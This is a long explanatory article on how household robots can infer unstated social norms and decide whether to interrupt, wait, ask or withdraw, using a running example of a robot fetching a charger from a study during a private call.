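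The person watching through the camera may also be someone from the household. According to the product page, owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a headset, so Sam could look into the study from work. Participants in the household study worried about this kind of use. One mother suggested that a parent could send the robot into a child's room, and her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off. The mother then imagined the two of them taking turns switching it on and off.

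In a survey of 825 Americans, *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* found that people's comfort with care technologies depended on having privacy controls and other options. Most rated all five proposed controls very or extremely important, but none was available at the time. In a shared home, it also matters who holds the controls. Sam could approve an operator's session for three o'clock without knowing that Priya had a client call then.

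## How a robot infers rules that nobody has stated

Once the robot recognises that Priya is on a private call, it still needs a rule for what to do about the charger, such as "stay out", "knock first" or "go in quietly". Nobody in the home has ever said which applies, so the robot has to observe the scene and what people do in it, and estimate which actions they expect, allow or forbid.

Unstated rules depend heavily on the setting. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) reports an experiment in which 100 people looked at pictures of places such as a library and a boardroom and typed what one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. Of the seven "supposed to" actions people mentioned most for each of eight scenes, 95% were unique to one scene. A robot therefore can't learn one list of good manners and apply it in every room.

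Researchers have not agreed on what belongs to a setting. Thompson and colleagues examined 58 robotics papers that prominently used the term "social context" and found that only four defined it. Two of those definitions covered only how people and robots were positioned or moving. A robot that used either definition could record that two people were approaching each other, but not that they were in a library.

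### Writing a rule down with its uncertainty

Sarathy and colleagues write each norm as a context, a status (obligatory, forbidden or permitted) and an action, and attach two numbers between 0 and 1. The lower number, belief, is the weight of evidence for the norm. The upper number, plausibility, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. A robot that has no evidence about a norm gives it [0, 1], while one that has seen plenty of evenly split evidence gives it something close to [0.5, 0.5], a difference that a single probability of 0.5 would hide.

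Each new piece of evidence changes both numbers in the same way:

new value = p₁ × old value + p₂ × value according to the new evidence

The two weights add up to 1, and p₂ is larger for a source that the robot trusts more. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot enters a reading room and considers the rule "do not speak in this room", starting from [0, 1]:

| Evidence | Weight p₂ | Value | New interval |
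|---|---|---|---|
| A sign asks for silence | 0.4 | 1 | [0.40, 1.00] |
| Two visitors chat | 0.2 | 0 | [0.32, 0.80] |
| A librarian hushes them | 0.4 | 1 | [0.59, 0.88] |

The robot now leans towards silence but has not dismissed the visitors' behaviour. The order of the evidence affects the interval. If the robot had seen the visitors before the sign, its interval at that point would have been [0.40, 0.88] instead of [0.32, 0.80]. The interval also narrows with every update, even when the sources contradict each other, so a narrow interval means only that the robot has seen a lot of evidence.

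The method can fail badly if the robot misidentifies the setting. Sarathy and colleagues tested it on people's answers about which actions were permitted in a library and a boardroom. They simulated two learners moving from one room to the other. The first always identified its room correctly, while the second was uncertain near the threshold and counted what it observed there towards both rooms.

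In the survey, 42% of people said that talking was allowed in the library. The first learner's final interval, [0.27, 0.64], contains that figure. The second learner's final interval, [0.57, 0.78], is narrower but excludes it. Priya's study is a harder case because the setting changes when her call starts, without the robot crossing a threshold.

The survey also gave the learners unusually good evidence, because people had answered a direct question about what was allowed. In a home, the robot mostly sees behaviour, and the method can count a quiet person as a supporter of silence when that person may just have nothing to say. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) wrote in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that there was still no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, so a format like this one is best treated as an engineering proposal.

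### Working backwards from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and software searches for the behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for rewards or penalties that would explain it. Given a record of what people did and a list of features that might have mattered to them, it estimates a weight for each feature. A common version assumes that people nearly always choose an option that is much better than the others, but choose almost at random when the options are about equal.

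Suppose that two armchairs face each other in a lounge. The straight route between them is 6 m long and the way round is 8 m. If each metre costs 1 and passing between the chairs costs an unknown amount c, the chance that someone goes round is:

P(detour) = e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁽⁶⁺ᶜ⁾)

If c were zero, about 12% of people would take the longer route. If 90% take it when people are sitting in the chairs, c is about 4.2, which means people are as reluctant to walk through a conversation as to walk an extra 4.2 m. A planner could use a figure like this to set how heavily it penalizes intrusion.

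The result can be wrong if the list of features is incomplete. For example, if a coffee table stands between the chairs but isn't on the list, the software will count people's avoidance of the table as politeness.

### Reading rules from how people left a room

A robot that has just arrived in a home has no recordings of anyone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that the room is evidence of what people want, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room for some time, so she probably cares about keeping it intact.

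The software considers different preferences that Alice might have. For each, it works out every sequence of actions that could have led to the room as it now is, and adds up their probabilities:

P(room | preferences) = Σ P(past actions | preferences)

The method selects the preferences that make the room's current state most likely, then combines them with the robot's task. In one example, the robot reached a door without breaking a vase. The researchers compared this method with a simpler rule that penalised any change to the room. A robot following that rule immediately broke a moving toy train, because breaking the train kept it in the same place.

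The method fails if Alice never had the chance to do damage. When her usual route was far from the vase, the software learned almost nothing about the vase, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when the researchers did not give the software Alice's starting point, because some of the routes it then considered passed the vase.

The inference also requires a room that shows traces of what people did. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a pristine carpet, from which a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on it. The carpets in Shah and colleagues' rooms showed no footprints, so the room would look the same whether or not Alice minded walking on them.

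Deference usually leaves no physical trace either, because knocking, waiting or lowering one's voice doesn't change the room. A robot using this method might therefore learn not to tidy the papers on Priya's desk, but it would be unlikely to learn not to talk over her call.

Shah and colleagues used small grid worlds in which software could list every possible past and was given the effect of every action. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the full list with trained networks that simulate backwards from the present. The software compares these simulated pasts with what someone with the currently estimated preferences would have done, and adjusts the estimate until the two match. In some cases, it could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a simulated body in motion. These tests are still far from a lived-in home, where the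 robot would have no simulator of what everyone does during the week.

### Habits, constraints and norms

In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so a robot should not infer that he likes it messy.

A robot can't always tell from people's behaviour whether they are following a norm. Suppose nobody enters the study between two and four for a month. Perhaps nobody needs anything from it then (a habit), the door is locked (a constraint), or everyone in the home thinks it would be wrong to walk in on Priya while she works (a norm). The robot would record the same behaviour in all three cases. If it mistakes the habit for a norm, it will stay out unnecessarily, and the opposite mistake will make it intrude.

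To tell these explanations apart, the robot needs to see a situation where they predict different behaviour, such as when Sam urgently wants a stapler from the study. More observations like the ones it already has won't help. If staying out is only a habit, Sam will go in. If the door is locked, Sam will try the handle. If there is a norm, Sam will probably wait until four, and anyone who doesn't wait may be told off.

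Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people make this kind of inference. They proposed that people treat a desire as belonging to one person and a norm as shared, so several people's actions can be evidence about the same norm. In one of their stories, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey asked Bailey to return it.

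A robot could make the same calculation. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the rule "do not enter during calls" exists, then sees someone enter during a call. If 10% of people would enter with the rule in place and 60% would without it, the probability falls to 14%. Priya then tells the person off. If she would do that 40% of the time with the rule in place and 5% of the time without it, the probability rises to 57%. The breach and the reprimand together leave the robot slightly more confident in the rule than it was at the start.

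Tan and Ong's models, which combined norms with desires, closely matched the average judgements of their 200 American participants. Models with norms alone did much worse. But the participants read plain descriptions of what each person did, and many were already sure that the norms existed. A robot would have to recognise a reprimand in a frown or a pushed door. People also let many small breaches pass, so silence after one is weak evidence that no rule exists. (When the robot itself commits the breach, people's reactions can also serve as training data.)

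### Asking people to rate a robot's actions

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by asking people directly what a robot should do. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) introduces MANNERS-DB, a dataset of 1,000 simulated living-room scenes. It contains 15 opinions per scene on robot actions such as vacuuming, carrying food and starting a conversation, each rated from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate").

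They trained a neural network to predict the ratings from 29 facts about a scene, including the number of people, the distance to the nearest child and whether music was playing. It also estimated how uncertain each prediction was. Its typical error was 0.48 points when it learned all the actions together and 0.63 when it learned them one after another. (These are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily.)

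Being near people made vacuuming and carrying large objects less appropriate but made starting a conversation more appropriate.

None of the 29 facts describes what people are doing, so the network would receive the same input for two people arguing as for two people playing cards if they stood in the same places. The facts also came straight from the simulator, whereas a robot would have to extract them from its sensors.

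General knowledge can fill some of these gaps but cannot settle a household's preferences. Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024), in *GRACE*, give the example of a robot that can guess it should not vacuum during a party but not whether to do it before or after. Their system, GRACE, combines a language model's guesses with people's explanations. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates from the scene whether people would agree about the robot's actions.
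2. If they would, the system uses the language model's rating. This is an average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives each. If the model gives 60% to a rating of 2 and 40% to a rating of 3, the result is 2.4.
3. If they would not, a second network corrects the model's ratings with the help of a person's explanation. Software first sorts the explanation into seven categories, such as whether people are busy and whether the action is safe.

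The researchers used an extended dataset, MannersDB+, with three kinds of robot and 3,000 scenes. GPT-4o's ratings alone had an error of 1.37 points. Networks that corrected language models' ratings without explanations had errors of 1.21 to 1.28, and adding explanations reduced the errors to 1.08 or 1.09. These errors can't be compared with the 0.48 above because the datasets differ.

Some of that gain probably came from hints about the answer, because the people giving explanations were justifying their own ratings, which the network had to predict. To get the same help in a home, the robot would have to ask someone for their reasons before acting, which could itself be an interruption.

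The classifier used to decide when to ask was also weak. On the extended dataset, its best score was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the original dataset, which had about 15 opinions per scene instead of three, it reached 0.64. People who attempted the same task scored 0.45 and 0.50, so predicting disagreement may be hard. Doğan and colleagues had not yet tried GRACE on a robot.

*Mind the Context* (2026) builds on these ratings. It combines MannersDB+ with a second dataset, OfficeDB, to train software that keeps learning as its surroundings change. The study averages the ratings for each scene. If half the raters gave an action 1 and half gave it 5, the average would be 3, a rating none of them chose.

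Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, instead predict each person's own rating, in much the same way that a streaming service predicts which films someone will like. If two people have agreed about many scenes, one person's rating of a new scene is a clue to the other's. In its basic form, the prediction is:

rating = (person × scene) · action + person's offset + scene's offset + overall offset

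The software represents each person, scene and action as a list of learned numbers. The person's offset allows for someone who rates every action harshly. This approach improved predictions on both MannersDB+ and the navigation dataset SocNav1. But the 444 people who rated scenes for MannersDB+ each rated about 21 on average, and a visitor to Priya's home will have rated none, so for visitors the software would have to rely mostly on information about the scene.

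### Signs, calendars and general knowledge

A language model or VLM has general knowledge from its training, and a designer can add rules retrieved from a document, the text of a sign or an instruction from the household. Adding rules is not always useful, since retrieved rules helped little in the NormAct tests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, use GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to list the assumptions behind an order and the evidence that would test them. Someone who tells a robot to "enter the room and talk to them", for example, assumes that the people inside are willing to be disturbed. The robot then looks for a sign or a closed door, or consults a calendar. When queried again, the model drops any suspicion that the evidence does not support.

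If several problems remain, the system ranks safety first, then norms, then coordination between users, and finally efficiency. It explains the problem and may ask for permission, suggest an alternative or refuse.

The researchers tested the system in ten everyday situations, five times each, and it responded as expected in 44 of the 50 trials. In one situation, the order to enter conflicted with a "Do Not Disturb" sign, and the system asked for permission or stayed out all five times. Across all 50 trials, it identified the right kind of problem 88% of the time, compared with 46% for a language model that predicted the answer without checking any evidence.

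In a separate text-only test, the model recognised the "Do Not Disturb" problem in all ten trials when the description included information from a smart door sign, a smart lock and a calendar, and in none when the researchers removed that information. The model could evidently interpret such a sign, but without the added information, the order contained no reason to stay out. This part of the test therefore shows the value of the evidence more than any gap in the model's knowledge of manners.

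A "Do Not Disturb" sign also nearly states the rule, but Priya has not hung one. Her robot would have to rely on a half-closed door and perhaps a calendar entry. Either can be out of date, for example if nobody has touched the door since morning or a call runs past its scheduled end. The ten situations did not include a sign that someone had forgotten to take down.

### Whose rule counts

Zhang and colleagues' system did worst when people disagreed. In one situation, a parent wanted the television off and a child wanted it on. In another, a doctor wanted to continue a treatment and the patient wanted to stop. The system responded as expected in three of five trials in each situation. The system ranks safety above efficiency, but it does not rank one person above another.

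A fixed ranking of people would not solve this. Doctors usually have more authority over treatment, but a patient's refusal can matter more than the doctor's plan. The expected response in that situation was to negotiate or refer the decision to someone with authority, rather than act on one person's word. Similarly, Sam may reasonably decide when the robot cleans the kitchen, but has much less standing to decide how much Priya minds being interrupted.

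Some rules apply only to certain people. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* investigates whether people infer who a norm applies to from evidence, rather than simply being biased against outsiders. A robot has to make this inference too. If it sees Sam enter the study without knocking, it could conclude that nobody needs to knock, that residents don't need to, or that only Sam is exempt. More observations of Sam would fit all three conclusions, but watching a guest might help the robot choose between them.

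Even then, the rules people follow with each other may not apply to a robot. Priya may let Sam walk in because Sam knows when to be quiet, but still want a machine with a camera to knock. Ratings such as those in MANNERS-DB are more useful here because people judged a robot's actions, not another person's.

Culture adds another difficulty. Tan and Ong's participants were American, and the people who rated MANNERS-DB were English speakers. A robot in a home elsewhere could start with their answers, but it should be quick to revise them based on what people there do and say.

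### Keeping several candidate rules

When the evidence is this thin, a robot should not choose the likeliest rule and forget the others. For Priya's door, it could keep a record like this one:

| Candidate rule | Whom it binds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out when the door is half closed | Everyone | A guest waited in the hall | Sam went in |
| Knock first | Everyone except Sam | A guest knocked and Priya answered | Priya ignored a knock |
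| The door's position means nothing | Nobody | The door was half closed when the study was empty | Priya objected when someone walked in |

Each candidate can have its own interval. If the robot records where its evidence came from, it can correct that evidence later. For example, if it discovers that Priya was out when the guest waited in the hall, it can remove that observation without starting again.

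The candidates may also support the same action for different reasons. All three allow the robot to look for another charger in the bedroom, for example, so it can run this errand without choosing between them. The record also shows which observations would be most informative. Another visit to the study by Sam would provide little evidence about the second rule, since it exempts Sam, but seeing how Priya responds to a guest who walks straight in would help to distinguish all three.

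Rules also change. The update used in the reading room gives extra weight to recent evidence, which is a drawback when the order of events is accidental. But if Priya changes jobs and stops taking calls at home, this weighting lets the robot gradually drop the old rule as it sees people walk in without anyone objecting.

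## When to carry on, wait, ask or leave

At Priya's half-closed door, the robot must choose what to do with only a rough estimate of the chance that she is busy and several candidate rules, none of them certain. One method is to give each action's possible outcomes a value, weight each value by its probability, and choose the action with the highest total, known as its expected value.

The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this method to mixed-initiative software, in which either the user or the program can take the next step. His test program, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the chance p that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing. The expected value of opening the calendar was:

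value of acting = p × (value if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value if the user does not)

Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form. LookOut did nothing when p was low, asked when it was in the middle and acted when it was high. The thresholds between these choices depend on the situation. Unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is concentrating, so the program should require stronger evidence before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, so weaker evidence is enough.

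### The charger errand in numbers

Suppose that delivering the charger earns 3 points and intruding on Priya while she is busy loses 10. The robot estimates a 0.4 chance that she is busy. Asking from the doorway loses 2 points if she is busy and none if she is free. If the robot asks and she is busy, it then waits, and waiting loses 0.5 points but always ends in delivery.

| Choice | If Priya is free (0.6) | If Priya is busy (0.4) | Expected value |
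|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 3 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 1.8 − 2.8 = −1 |
| Ask | 3 | 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 |
| Wait | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should wait, even though Priya is probably free. But if Sam's need is urgent and waiting carries a penalty of 2, the value of waiting falls to 1.0. Asking is then worth 3 if she is free and 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 if she is busy, so its expected value is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. Carrying on is still worth −1, so the robot should ask.

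With p as the chance that Priya is busy and w as the cost of waiting, the values are:

- **carry on:** 3 − 10p
- **ask:** 3 − p(2 + w)
- **wait:** 3 − w

At p = 0.4, asking is better than waiting when w is above about 1.3. If w stays at 0.5, the robot should ask only when p is below 0.2.

Leaving makes sense when the need would pass before the wait ended. Suppose Sam is about to go out, so the penalty for waiting is 3.5, and Priya is 80% likely to be busy. Waiting is then worth −0.5. Asking, and giving up if she is busy, is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. Both values are negative, so the robot should go back to Sam without the charger.

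The model's numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the harm of an intrusion against the value of a phone charger. The model treats Priya as either busy or free and leaves out her client. It also counts each errand separately, although a fifth interruption in one afternoon is probably worse than the first, and a household that finds the robot annoying may switch it off. It adds Sam's gains to Priya's losses as if they belonged to one person.

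Waiting does not always end in delivery either, and its drawbacks depend on how long it lasts. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) studied 113 office workers at Microsoft who had set their own rules for when they counted as busy. Over three working days, their 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. Software that held messages until the person was free, up to a fixed limit, could therefore avoid many interruptions with little delay. In one worker's email log, a four-minute limit would have cut alerts at busy times from 20 to 4 in a week.

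A client call can last much longer than 43 seconds, so a robot that plans on a short wait will underestimate how much waiting delays its task. It also needs to decide what to do when its time limit runs out. The email software delivered the message at its limit, even if the person was still busy. At Priya's door, it would be better for the robot to go back and tell Sam about the delay.

### What a question costs

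A question interrupts Priya just as a knock does, which is why the model charges 2 for it when she is busy.

Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to measure this cost with 30 students. Each student memorised ten words and walked to a workstation to write them down, while a robot fetched the right pen. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked one question per trial about where the student was going. Across 450 trials, the researchers varied the wording, timing and distance.

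Students recalled about 75% of the words whether or not the robot asked a question, but they rated it as less helpful when it did, usually by less than one point out of five. They found it significantly more distracting when it asked the open question "What station are you going to?" or called from 5 m away than in the trial without a question. Yes-or-no questions had no such effect.

The trial without a question always came first, so some of the difference in ratings may be due to participants having done 15 more rounds of the same task. Each question and answer also took only about five seconds. The results still suggest that a robot should not assume a question was no burden just because the person's work did not suffer. At Priya's door, "May I come in?" would probably be better than "When will you be free?", and either would be better than a shout from the kitchen.

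Some questions are avoidable. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Each question carried a penalty of one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. Limiting agents to between one and three questions per task cut the penalties by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. A household robot may gain less from such a limit because it often cannot look up the answer, but it has no reason to ask Priya where the charger is when it can see the charger on her desk.

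A robot can also combine questions. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel suggested grouping several messages into one alert, which may be a little more distracting than a single message but delivers more information. They also measured an alert's value against what would happen without it. If Priya is likely to come out for coffee in ten minutes, asking her now saves Sam only ten minutes.

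In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a threshold that represents the burden of interrupting. The threshold is high just after a question, to discourage repeated ones, and then falls steadily to a minimum. This rule is simple, but it ignores how serious a mistake would be, so the robot would be as ready to ask which of two identical mugs someone wants as which of two medicines.

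### When to keep looking

The robot could also pause in the hall and observe before choosing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea behind this, the value of information, to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). That value is how much the information improves the decision, minus whatever is lost in getting it.

Suppose a short pause would reveal for certain whether Priya is busy. The robot would then go in if she is free, for a value of 3, and wait if she is busy, for a value of 2.5. The expected value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.8, compared with 2.5 for waiting without looking, so the pause is worthwhile if the delay lowers the value by less than 0.3. In the urgent case, the same knowledge brings a larger gain, from 1.4 to 2.2, but each minute of delay is also worse for Sam.

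Most observations are less conclusive. If a glimpse through the door would only move the estimate from 0.4 to 0.3 or 0.5, the robot should wait either way, so looking has no benefit and could intrude on Priya's privacy.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the answer to a question has positive value only if it changes what the software believes, what it has permission to do, or the value of its options. A robot that is almost certain Priya is free may still have a reason to knock, because her answer can give it permission, which it can't get by watching her.

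The robot could also search for another charger. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a formula for how each failed search for missing information lowers a software agent's chance of success on the next one. The same formula works for objects. If there is a 60% chance that a spare charger is in the bedroom, and each search would find it half the time if it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so the robot should soon stop searching.

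In their model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working until the answer arrives. A robot could likewise send Priya a silent message and empty the dishwasher while it waits. If it found a spare charger first, it could withdraw the message, which it couldn't do with a spoken question, although the notification might already have disturbed her.

### Emergencies

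In the charger model, going straight in is better than asking and then waiting once the cost of waiting exceeds 8. Few errands are nearly that urgent, but warning someone of a fire is. Sasabuchi and colleagues use a house fire as their example of a message that should interrupt a phone call. The robot needn't ask whether Priya is busy, because it should warn her whatever she answers. The warning is also for her own benefit, so it is easier to justify than interrupting her with a request that Sam calls urgent.

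A possible fall is harder because the robot may not know that anything is wrong. Suppose it hears a thud from the bathroom and estimates a 5% chance of a fall. The harm is rated 30 for walking in on someone who is fine and 500 for leaving someone on the floor. The expected harm is then 0.05 × 500 = 25 for staying out and 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 for going in, so the robot should not simply open the door.

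But the robot can take a few seconds to call out first. If 60% of people who had fallen would fail to answer, compared with 10% of those who were fine, silence raises the chance of a fall to 24%. The expected harm is then 120 for staying out and about 23 for going in, so the robot should now enter instead of staying out.

This suggests that a robot should override deference only when delay risks serious harm and the robot can reduce that harm by intruding, if only by calling for help. The exception should cover only what the emergency requires. For example, a robot that enters the bathroom after a fall has no reason to keep recording once help arrives. Designers may also prefer fixed rules for fires and falls to a fresh calculation each time, because people can learn and check fixed rules, and because a small error in a calculated probability could keep the robot outside.

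People disagree about how far such an exception should reach. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, described a man who had nearly fallen twice and let a robot monitor him in the bathroom, but not while he undressed. They asked 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff whether the robot should stop filming immediately if he told it to. The medical staff leaned towards stopping, with an average score of 5.28, while the care workers leaned towards continuing, with an average of 3.82. The researchers' compromise was to extract only the positions of the man's joints from the camera image. They did not ask older people the same question.

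One solution is to agree on the exception in advance. The review *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies* summarises a Canadian study by Londei and colleagues of 25 older people who had fallen before. After watching a video about camera-based fall detection, 96% were at least partly in favour, but only 48% said they would use it. The others would consider it only if they had to live alone or their health got worse. People can therefore approve of an emergency exception in general without consenting to a camera in their own bathroom today.

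### An insistent robot and a selective one

The penalty of 10 for an intrusion is based on the assumption that people dislike being intruded on. An experiment in *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) complicates that assumption. In it, 32 volunteers, none of whom worked in a hospital, played a nurse preparing a tray of food, drink and pills for a patient. Each did the task twice in a mock hospital storeroom, with a robot that behaved differently each time.

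The insistent version followed the person closely and offered help when they turned or moved to another table. If the person spoke without facing the robot, it could ask them to look at it. The selective version kept its distance unless someone asked it to come or the situation suggested that they needed help. It answered questions whichever way the person was facing. Both versions used the same language model.

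| Measure (average, except preference) | Insistent | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness, out of 5 | 2.88 | 1.91 |
| Perceived intelligence, out of 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 |
| Time taken | 303 s | 342 s |
| Robot's utterances | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Person's utterances | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| Moves between tables | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| People who preferred it | 14 | 15 |

The remaining three people had no preference. The difference in intrusiveness is very unlikely to be due to chance. The selective robot spoke almost as often as the insistent one, so the difference probably came more from where the robot stood and when it spoke than from how often it spoke.

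People who preferred the insistent robot acknowledged that it was more intrusive but valued its company in an unfamiliar place. Some participants felt less supported and more isolated with the selective robot. These responses may mean that intrusion can feel like support, in which case a robot should be more forward with a newcomer than with an experienced nurse.

Alternatively, preference may be a poor guide to how much a robot imposes on people. Someone choosing between two robots judges everything about them, including how quickly they finished the task, so a person can resent a robot's hovering and still choose that robot.

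The comments suggest that many participants noticed the intrusion and accepted it in return for company, which fits both readings. Repeating the experiment with trained nurses would help tell the two readings apart. If nurses also found the insistent robot intrusive but didn't prefer it, its help would explain the original participants' preference better than any liking for the intrusion. The even split is also imprecise because only 29 people chose, so the share who would prefer the selective robot could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%.

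Every participant was the person the robot was helping. The robot would hover near Priya without helping her, so even a clear preference among participants for the insistent robot would be weak evidence of what she would accept.

### When one person benefits and another pays

LookOut's user got both the benefit of the calendar and the annoyance of the interruption, so it made sense to subtract the annoyance from the benefit. On the charger errand, Sam gets the benefit but Priya gets most of the annoyance, so the result depends on how much weight the designer gives her.

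If the software gives the burden on Priya full weight, the robot waits. At one-fifth weight, the value of asking rises to 2.64, above the 2.5 for waiting. If the software ignores the burden on her, carrying on is worth 3 and the robot goes in. Tuning the robot to satisfy its owner has much the same effect as giving Priya less weight.

A reasonable default is for the person who wants something to put up with the inconvenience of getting it. Sam made the request and can decide whether it is worth a wait, while Priya has not agreed to anything. The robot should therefore take its questions to Sam first, as the system in *WSM-Aware HRI* by Zhang and colleagues does when it finds a "Do Not Disturb" sign.

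Sam's answer also has a value. Suppose the robot thinks the need is equally likely to be urgent or ordinary. Without asking Sam, its best choice is to wait, which is worth 1.75 on average. If it knew which kind of need it was, it would wait when the need was ordinary (2.5) and ask Priya when it was urgent (1.4), for an average of 1.95. Asking Sam is therefore worthwhile if doing so lowers the total value by less than 0.2, as it probably does if Sam is sitting in the kitchen.

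The default should not let bystanders veto every errand, since some, such as fetching Sam's inhaler, justify disturbing Priya. But Sam should not be able to get the robot past her door just by calling everything urgent. The robot could ask what the charger is for, or limit how often one person's errands may interrupt another in a day. Such a limit would also help keep small disturbances that each seem acceptable from adding up for Priya over a week.

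At work, a robot can inconvenience people who are neither the requester nor an obvious bystander. Rosenthal and Veloso's *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* considers robots that need someone to press a lift button or make coffee. If nobody is nearby, the robot can wait or fetch someone from an office, which saves the robot time but inconveniences that person.

Totals can hide such a transfer. In one version of the hospital simulation by Siwek and Świetlicka, the dispatch software did not account for the help that robots would need from porters. Counted as a total, the robots freed 31 minutes of staff time a day. But the porters had to help the robots when other work was due, and deliveries and robots together displaced 11 more minutes of that work a day than deliveries did without robots.

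Language models do not yet settle such conflicts reliably. In LUDIUS, a simulated household built by Kim and colleagues, every leading model did worst on the episodes about requests that affect several people, especially when the requests competed.

Whether a robot stops to help someone can also depend on how software presents the scene to the model controlling it. Sasabuchi and colleagues showed GPT-4o seven videos of people trying to engage with a robot that was already on an urgent task for someone else. The model had the robot help the person in front of it in two of the seven when given the images, and in all seven when given a written description and a note on whether the person was looking at the robot. In neither case had the researchers told the model whose need mattered more.

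## How a robot stops and withdraws

A robot that has decided to leave can still intrude on its way out. Suppose it entered Priya's study before noticing her call, and its arm is now halfway to the charger. To withdraw, it has to:

1. stop without dropping anything or blocking her laptop's camera
2. show that it has noticed her
3. move away, and end the conversation if it has started one
4. find somewhere to wait
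5. decide whether to go back
6. tell Sam that it has not brought the charger

### Stopping safely

Freezing is the quickest way to stop, but it would leave the robot's arm in front of Priya and perhaps in her client's view. Cutting the power could be worse, because some arms sag without it and some grippers let go. If the robot is holding the charger, it should put the charger down or keep hold of it, then draw in its arm before moving away. If it is carrying a mug of tea, it should take the tea with it.

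A safety stop has to override the robot's withdrawal when its arm is about to hit someone. *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper's paper on warehouse robots at Amazon, notes that emergency stops typically cancel any considerate movement the designers had planned. The robot therefore needs a way to resume its withdrawal afterward.

The way a robot stops can also attract attention. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had people spend a short time with a robotic arm that seemed interested in what they were doing, then switched it off. Most participants interpreted the switch-off movement as if the robot had "died" when the researchers had not designed it, but most said the robot "went to sleep" when they had. An arm that slumped beside Priya's keyboard would probably distract her more than one that folded itself away.

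### Showing that it has noticed

Many of the warehouse workers wanted a sign that a robot had noticed them, and most groups suggested that it should at least stop briefly. But a stop doesn't always mean the robot has noticed someone. One worker saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason and concluded that it could probably stop for a person, without knowing whether it could detect people at all.

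A robot can show that it is giving way by backing up a short distance. *Back-off* (2021) compared this movement with three others in videos shown to 167 people, who found it the clearest sign that the robot was giving way. Another 78 people then met a real robot at a bottleneck. It either stopped and waited, reversed 19 cm in one second, or reversed 54 cm in three. On the second meeting, people got past more efficiently when the robot made the short reverse than when it only stopped. By the third, the robot delayed them little whatever it did, so backing up may help visitors more than residents.

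*Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021) had a similar result with 102 people who watched videos of a robot giving way at a doorway. A retreat was the most socially acceptable of the signals tested. However, *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review, describes a study in which people preferred a robot that stopped to let them pass when their paths crossed. Stopping may be enough at a crossing, where it leaves the person's path clear, but a robot that stops in a doorway may be standing where the person needs to walk.

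Reinhardt and Bengler (2021), in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, asked how far a robot should back off. In virtual reality, 50 people adjusted robots of different sizes until each reversed just far enough to make its meaning clear. They chose 64 cm on average, over about one second. For a robot seen from the side, the researchers' model gives:

distance in metres = 0.51 + 0.20 × length of the robot

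A robot half a metre long should therefore reverse 61 cm, and a one-metre robot should reverse only 10 cm further. The researchers had explained the movement to the participants, so these distances may not suit someone who has never seen it.

Reversing 64 cm in a second is also more than three times the real robot's speed, and the warehouse workers disliked sudden reverses. A short, slow movement is probably better beside Priya's desk. But she is not trying to get past the robot, and these experiments did not test whether seated people would understand the robot's backing away as a sign that it has noticed they are busy.

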